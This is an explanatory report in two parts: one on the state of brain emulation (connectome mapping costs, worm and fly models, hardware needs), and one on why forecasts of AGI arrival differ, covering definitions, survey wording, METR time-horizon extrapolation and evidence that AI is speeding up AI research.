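Other signals travel further but show less detail. Functional MRI covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, and each cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons. Ultrasound needs short wavelengths to show fine detail, but these fade sooner. Current ultrasound resolves about a tenth of a millimetre, several times the width of a neuron.

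Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain is "permanently out of reach". "Permanently" is a strong word for a conclusion based on known methods, and they mention a speculative method that would use ultrasound to power and read many tiny implants. But they know of no method that could record every neuron even in a mouse in the foreseeable future. Anyone who wants to emulate a mammal will therefore have to infer from the structure of most of its neurons what they do.

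### From tissue to wiring diagram

Dead tissue is much easier to study, because it doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they need. They first pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure. Then they remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible, and cut it into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) in the finished image should represent a cube 10 to 20 nanometres across.

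Software lines up the pictures and works out which patches in neighbouring slices belong to the same neuron. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 pictures spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made one mistake every 50,000 pictures on average, it would trace only about 37% of such fibres correctly, and with one every 10,000, fewer than 1%. Human proofreaders therefore have to find the places where it has split one neuron into pieces or joined two together.

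The worm's connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years to map. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the work, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens.

By 2024 the FlyWire project had mapped the brain of a female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but proofreading still took 33 person-years, or roughly 19 minutes per neuron. In 2025 another team released a map of a male's complete central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

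The largest maps of mammal brains cover about a cubic millimetre. The MICrONS project imaged that much of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Its researchers had recorded many of these neurons while the mouse watched films, so the data include both the cells' connections and their activity. By January 2025, people had proofread the fibres of only about 1,700 of the neurons.

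The human sample came from the temporal cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. The original release included 104 cells that experts had proofread, spending more than three and a half hours on each.

### The price of a mammal

The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each, or $86 billion at $1 each. Mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion or $70 million at the same prices.

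*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the project (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025), shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, whereas between 1986 and 2025 it halved about every five years.

AI could make proofreading much cheaper, even for mammal brains, which are harder to proofread than fish brains because their neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. A 2025 preprint describes an AI system called PATHFINDER that lets proofreaders do 84 times as much work in the same time. If this holds for other data, the $400 cost would fall to less than $5.

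Imaging would then be the larger expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would take about four years to image a mouse brain if they ran continuously, or about 700,000 hours of microscope time. At their figure of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, imaging alone would cost $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion, or $10 to $50 per neuron. Reaching $1 per neuron therefore requires much cheaper microscopy as well as better software.

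Expansion microscopy may offer a less expensive way to map a brain. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, so that an ordinary light microscope can show details it would normally blur. One team enlarged pieces of mouse cortex about sixteenfold and traced the neurons in them about as accurately as with an electron microscope. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope. But the light microscope is a standard, relatively inexpensive instrument, so a laboratory could buy many more of them.

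The method also keeps the tissue's proteins in place, so researchers can label them. In a related technique, viruses give each neuron its own combination of 18 proteins as a barcode. Software can then recognise that two fragments belong to the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing.

Storing the images of a mouse's brain, at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, would take about 1 exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. A human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the 16 zettabytes that one forecast gave for all the world's digital storage in 2025. The project's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives half as much for both species, which is what one byte per voxel would produce. Storage probably won't be the main obstacle, because software can already compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing.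 That would reduce the mouse images to about 8 petabytes and the human images to between 16 and 22 exabytes.

### Simulation and emulation

A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a simulation, because it matches the original's outputs without reproducing what caused them. An emulation would produce the same outputs from the same causes, so it would either remember the childhood event or report that it had no such memory.

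The web edition lists the requirements for a minimal emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent diverse types of cell, and work on the timescale of spikes. Each neuron must be at least a "point neuron", which has a voltage and fires but has no branches. A model could meet all these conditions and still be inaccurate, so researchers would also have to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

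### What the worm models do

The worm C. elegans should be the easiest animal to emulate, with only about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram that is four decades old. Volunteers and researchers have been building a virtual one, OpenWorm, since 2011. It has a detailed body that can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, the nervous system sent signals to the muscles and received no feedback from the body.

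BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates a worm's neurons, body and surroundings together. The neurons drive 96 muscles, the body moves through a simulated fluid, and what the worm senses there feeds back into the neurons. It zigzags towards attractive chemicals much as a real worm does. But it has only 136 neurons, fewer than half as many as a real worm, and its designers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. It also does very little apart from this movement, whereas real worms search for food, sleep, and learn which smells mean danger.

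Simeon and colleagues left out the wiring and instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds. Based on how the predictions improved with more data, extending them to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. By the definitions above, this is a simulation, however good the predictions become.

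### Has anyone emulated a fly?

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model that turned FlyWire's map into a program, the closest anyone has come to running the map of a whole brain. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up the spikes it receives while its voltage leaks away, and fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The map determines which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits the others depends on which chemical it is predicted to release.

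That left one number to choose, the strength of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the model. The team set it using a circuit they already understood, so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Then they activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on feeding and grooming in real flies. The model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone can be used to predict a good deal about function.

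Set against the minimum requirements, the model does fairly well:

| Requirement | The fly model of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | About 91%, if the brain has 140,000 |
| Accurate map of the synapses | Yes, but without direct electrical connections |
| Diverse cell types | Mainly excitatory and inhibitory |
| At least point neurons | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes |

Whether the model covers the "whole brain" depends on the edition of the report. The threshold is at least 90% of the neurons in the full report, and at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume in the web edition. The model falls short more clearly on cell types, because apart from their connections all its neurons work in nearly the same way. They are also silent until stimulated, unlike the neurons in a living brain. It is fair to call the model a near-emulation of the fly's brain, but the tests covered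 two circuits in an animal with more than 100 distinguishable behaviours.

A video of a virtual fly walking would not be enough to show that someone had emulated a whole fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed virtual body and trained an ordinary artificial network to control it, without using a map of a fly's brain. It walks, flies and makes sharp turns like a real fly. FlyWire's map also stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which helps to control the legs and has about 33,000 neurons in the male. If someone connects the brain model to a virtual body through a trained controller, the controller may be producing the walking. One way to find out would be to scramble the brain model's wiring and see whether the virtual fly still walks.

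The field is so small that the people who judge such claims often make them too. Shiu and four others wrote the report that set these criteria, and according to a disclosure in the web edition, he holds equity in the company Eon Systems.

### Why the wiring isn't enough

A connectome from an electron microscope shows where two neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects the other. That depends on which chemical the first neuron releases, and on which receptors the second one has and how many. The images show little about these, and they often miss the direct electrical connections between neurons, which are about 2 nanometres wide.

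Wiring maps also can't show signals that bypass the synapses. In one experiment on worms, researchers used light to switch on single neurons and measured how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of the worm that includes them.

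Recordings can supply some of the missing numbers, but different combinations of synapse strengths can produce the same activity, as in the crab's stomach. A model fitted to recordings may therefore match them with the wrong synapse strengths and fail when conditions change. To rule out the wrong combinations, researchers have to switch neurons on or off and see what happens.

That is a lot of work even in a fly, whose 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. The connectome helps, because only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If the others don't directly influence each other, about 2 million pairs remain to be tested. The worm experiment is a reason to doubt that assumption.

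Wiring also varies between individuals. Up to half of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age, although the worms are nearly identical genetically, so a model that combines one animal's wiring with another's activity might not describe either. But a simple model of one zebrafish circuit correctly predicted how groups of neurons in 20 larvae responded to eye position. The model was based on about 3,000 neurons from a different larva, with connection strengths taken from the number of synapses.

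The best test of whether a brain's activity can be predicted from its wiring will come from animals in which researchers have measured both. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's wiring. If researchers can find rules that predict the fish's activity from its wiring, they could try those rules on a mouse, where they can't record most of the neurons. A complete map of a mouse's brain would be of little use for emulation if they can't make these predictions in a fish.

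### Fitting a mouse into memory

Running the model is the easier part. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply. But each neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, mostly for its thousands of synapses, so a mouse's 70 million neurons need 1 to 2 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the largest chip they consider, has 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them. Spikes must then travel between chips, and slow links can delay the whole simulation.

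Memory may not be the main limit, though. The web edition estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at least 50 times the figure above. That would require five to ten of the H100 chips described earlier, about as many as would be needed for memory.

The web edition's estimate for running a human brain is 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The memory alone would require roughly 3,500 to 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. This is expensive but possible, and researchers in China have already run a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 smaller chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one day would take two to four months. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from brain scans. The model's activity resembled the scans, but the model was not a copy of any particular person's brain.

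The hardware needed to emulate a human brain is therefore much closer to being available than the data. The summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report also identifies the lack of good experimental data, not computers or algorithms, as the main barrier.

### Does AGI depend on any of this?

AGI probably doesn't require a brain emulation, since copying the brain is only one possible way to build a system that can do what people do. Developers built models that prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games before anyone had mapped even a mouse's brain. The summary compares AI to glass that imitates the sparkle of a diamond, and an emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. That difference is a good reason for a neuroscientist to want an emulation, but most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do.

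Brain research would matter more to AI developers if they got stuck. The brain is the only system we know of that learns for decades without losing most of what it knew, and developers who can't invent a way to do this could study how the brain does it. They would want to know the rule by which experience changes synapses more than they would want a map of the wiring.

Current maps are worst at showing how the brain changes as it learns, because a connectome records a single moment after death. Zanichelli and colleagues write that reliably tracking how the structure of neurons changes with experience is largely beyond the field's abilities. The web edition's list of minimum requirements doesn't include learning, so an emulation could qualify even if its synapses were as fixed as a language model's weights. Such a copy of a person would have the same memory problem as the forgetful prover.

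Small animals may still provide clues about how brains learn. Worms and zebrafish larvae can learn, and they are cheap enough to map in large numbers. Researchers could train some, leave others untrained and compare their connectomes, although untrained animals also differ from one another, which would make the effect of training hard to pick out. A learning rule found in a worm might not apply to people, but engineers could test it in an artificial network within weeks, without waiting for a brain emulation.

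An accurate emulation of a person, with working synapses that change, would itself be an AGI by most definitions, since it could do whatever that person could. It could be built without anyone understanding how intelligence works, but it is unlikely to be the first AGI. According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars each. Its estimate for a mouse is $1 billion or more. Its estimate for a human is $10 billion or more and "about a decade or more", with an international effort on the scale of the particle physics laboratory CERN. The $10 billion figure looks far too low, since mapping the neurons would cost $86 billion even at $1 each. The summary is also an appeal to funders, so its dates may be optimistic.

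Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money and people would speed up the mapping but wouldn't remove the limits on recording a living human brain. AGI is therefore unlikely to be an emulated person if it arrives within ten or fifteen years, though this is more plausible if it is fifty years away.

Progress in AI also makes emulation easier. Software like PATHFINDER already does much of the tracing, and better models might learn to predict what a synapse does from how it looks. If AGI came first, it could bring the first human emulation much closer.

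## Why do forecasts of AGI differ by decades?

In late 2026, forecasts of AGI range from "already here" to 2098. Most of the earliest dates come from people who build the systems. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September that he thought AGI had arrived. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, expects it in two to three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten, according to Tom's Guide. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg now gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2028. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its dates earlier, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

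Larger groups tend to give later dates. Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, combines estimates from nearly two thousand people on each of two AGI questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

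Among the sceptics, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus gave no date. LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September, and Marcus disputed the claims about GPT-6 Astra, the newspaper Expansión reported that month.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | What the forecast is about |
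|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | September 2026 | Already here | In April he described AGI as handling almost any intellectual task on a computer, with uneven skill |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Legg | Late November 2026 | 65% chance by 2028 | AGI, with no definition reported |
| Metaculus, first question | July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes several set tests |
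| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities |
| Metaculus, second question | July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About 2035 | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as people |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
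| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | 2098 | Machines can do every occupation |
| Marcus | September 2026 | Not here, no date | AGI |
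| LeCun | September 2026 | Not through language models, no date | Human-level intelligence |

The dates from Metaculus, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute are medians. Hassabis and Karpathy did not attach a probability to theirs.

### How much depends on the definition?

Two Metaculus questions give a rough idea of how much the definition of AGI affects the forecast. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The second question requires a longer Turing test, exams in dozens of subjects, and assembling a model car with a robot. Its forecast date is about four years later. Some of that gap may arise because different people answered the two questions, but it makes sense to expect the robot task to take extra time.

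Laboratory leaders use even more varied definitions. Buntz reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an interviewer in the spring that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Hassabis proposes a test that Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. According to Exame, the test is whether an AI system that knew only what people knew up to 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

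Definitions can't explain the whole range, though. Hassabis uses the Einstein Test, one of the strictest standards proposed, yet he gives one of the earliest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about matching good professionals, a lower standard, and their median date is about twenty years later. If they switched to his definition, the gap would probably widen.

Some forecasts that sound like forecasts of AGI are about other things. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several events people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including AI taking over AI research, visible effects on the physical world and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in October that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability across many fields, could be 12 to 18 months away. That is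 earlier than Hassabis's date for AGI, even though superintelligence is more advanced.

### One survey, two answers

The largest measured difference comes from the wording of a question. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 56 years later, in 2098.

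AI Impacts' previous survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also found a large gap. In 2023, its 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. Their dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, 2027 and 2037.

If anything, the order should be reversed. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The researchers therefore can't be right on both questions. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors aren't sure why the gap is so large. "Every task" may sound abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of nurses, judges and plumbers.

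Neither date is very reliable to the nearest decade. Quoting only one can give the impression that researchers expect AGI within a career (2042) or hardly expect it in their lifetimes (2098).

### A median with an "if" attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is the experts' median on the assumption that most panellists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this happening was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so these estimates put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, not 50%.

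The overall chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year must be later than 2050, but how much later depends on how the experts spread their probability over the rest of the century.

Multiplying the medians is only approximate because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The accurate method is to multiply each expert's two answers first, which gives 25%, 16% and 90%, and then take the median, which is 25%.

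Other forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that science continues without disruption. A reader who expects governments or companies to hold AI back should therefore expect later dates than these forecasts give, but the forecasts don't show how much later.

Forecasts can also differ because some give the most likely year and others give the median. When *AI 2027* was published, most of its authors thought the most likely year was close to 2027, according to one of them in the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*. AGI can't arrive before today but could take a century, which usually makes the median later than the most likely year. Someone can therefore name 2027 as the most likely single year and still think AGI will probably come later.

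### Turning a trend into a date

Forecasters who rely on trends often start with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The calculation needs a current horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If AGI requires a horizon of one working month, or 160 hours, that is ten times as long. Three doublings would give 128 hours and four would give 256, so reaching 160 takes about 3.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10). If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach 160 hours in about 13 months, in June 2027.

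The result changes with the target and the doubling time:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (160 hours) | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | February 2028 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | December 2028 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

All three doubling times have some support. In January 2026, METR estimated about three months for the period since 2024 and about seven for 2019 to 2025, and some later estimates are near four. Even with the same starting point and formula, the choice of doubling time changes the date by up to five years.

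Forecasts also depend on the choice of tasks and success rate. The horizon for 80% success had reached three hours by April 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about a fifth of 16 hours, so requiring 80% success adds more than two doublings, or roughly nine months at four months each. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. Starting from the easy-to-check tasks would make every date in the four-month column about 17 months earlier.

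The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach ten working years in mid-2028 instead of October 2029. It would pass any length by September 2029, because even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months in total. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last instead, the horizon would reach ten working years in late 2031.

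Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project used this method to predict when AI would become an automated coder, one so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By August they thought the method had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The table's dates are also for long, checkable software tasks. These dates apply to AGI only if AI's other abilities arrive at the same time, and results on freelance work and research give reasons to doubt that.

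### Other trends

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the amount above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

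This method makes the target less uncertain but requires a good estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which by the same calculation would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. With 1.04, the date would be spring 2030, more than two and a half years later. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the uplift.

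In August the project's three forecasters used the same model and much the same evidence. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they saw a 90% chance of it arriving were much further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

A forecaster can instead look at how well AI does across many kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what jobs involve. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based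 tasks by 2030.

This is good evidence of broad improvement, since it covers far more occupations than METR's tasks do. But success here only requires work of "minimally sufficient quality". Outperforming nine in ten professionals in every occupation is much harder, so someone who accepts the trend could expect AI to do most office writing adequately by 2030 and still agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

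### Will AI speed up AI research?

Most simple extrapolations assume a constant pace of progress, but the shortest forecasts assume that AI will speed up AI research. This process is called recursive self-improvement when each system helps build a better one with little human involvement.

Suppose one person thinks AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace and another thinks it needs forty. If the pace never changes, their dates for AGI are thirty years apart. If AI doubles the pace once, the dates are five and twenty years away, a gap of fifteen years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, starting at twice the old rate, ten years of progress take two and a half years and forty take about four years and four months. The dates are then less than two years apart, even though the two people still disagree strongly about how much work remains.

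In November METR published the best evidence so far on whether this is happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right, it isn't surprising that overall progress sped up much less, because research depends on more than how fast people work.

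80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The rate of progress rose by 90%, and AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of that, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR says the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report. The figure also covers only one company and abilities that are easy to measure.

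The finding surprised forecasters. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. This is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

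Lifland and colleagues checked their new dates with several methods. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the speed-up METR had found, gave February 2027. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027, and a projection of uplift gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it. The same group had been reassured in August when three methods agreed, but three months later it changed its forecast by years.

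Other people draw weaker conclusions from the same report. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Before METR's report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to triple in pace soon, so that six years of progress like that of 2018 to 2024 would take only two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A tripled pace is the top of METR's range for Anthropic today.

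### Who is asked, and what do they stand to gain?

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers may know about unreleased systems that university researchers have never seen.

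A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had written AI papers, and 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The poll defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much lower standard than beating people at every task, and the researchers answered almost two years after those surveyed by AI Impacts. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition, the date or the choice of people.

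In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said AGI existed or would come within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers. The AAAI survey on scaling could not show how common it was to hold both views.

People inside AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of this gap is reasonable, since much of the staff's work involves software, which AI does well. The staff also know more about the technology, but they own or hope to own shares in a company whose value depends on it.

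Forecasters can also have motives other than financial interest. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments and economists to take AI more seriously. The AI Futures Project uses its forecast to argue for a pause, and LeCun has co-founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models. We can't correct for all these motives by guessing at them, but we can check how earlier forecasts turned out.

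Experts and superforecasters differ a lot in what they know about AI, but when both groups answered the Forecasting Research Institute's carefully defined question, their medians were only three years apart, at 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Individuals can still disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey of experts, a quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes) by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

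### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Marcus says he has heard for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the remaining problems next year.

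More recent surveys have moved in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' median for machines doing every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A good forecast should change with new evidence, but not in a predictable direction. When the date keeps getting earlier, respondents have probably been too slow to account for the evidence.

Forecasts of specific results also tended to be too cautious. Todd, who has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself with what happened:

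| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
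| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were too low, and those of most experts and superforecasters were even lower. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that this proof passed the main technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not recognised it at the time of the report.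 Marcus had called such progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025.

These misses are a reason to expect AI to do well on future tests sooner than the typical forecaster thinks. They are weaker evidence about AGI because mathematics, coding and revenue are easy to measure, and models improve fastest where a computer can check the answers. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

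Laboratory leaders have made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted the other four as wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and the site chooses "the loudest" ones, which are probably more extreme than most.

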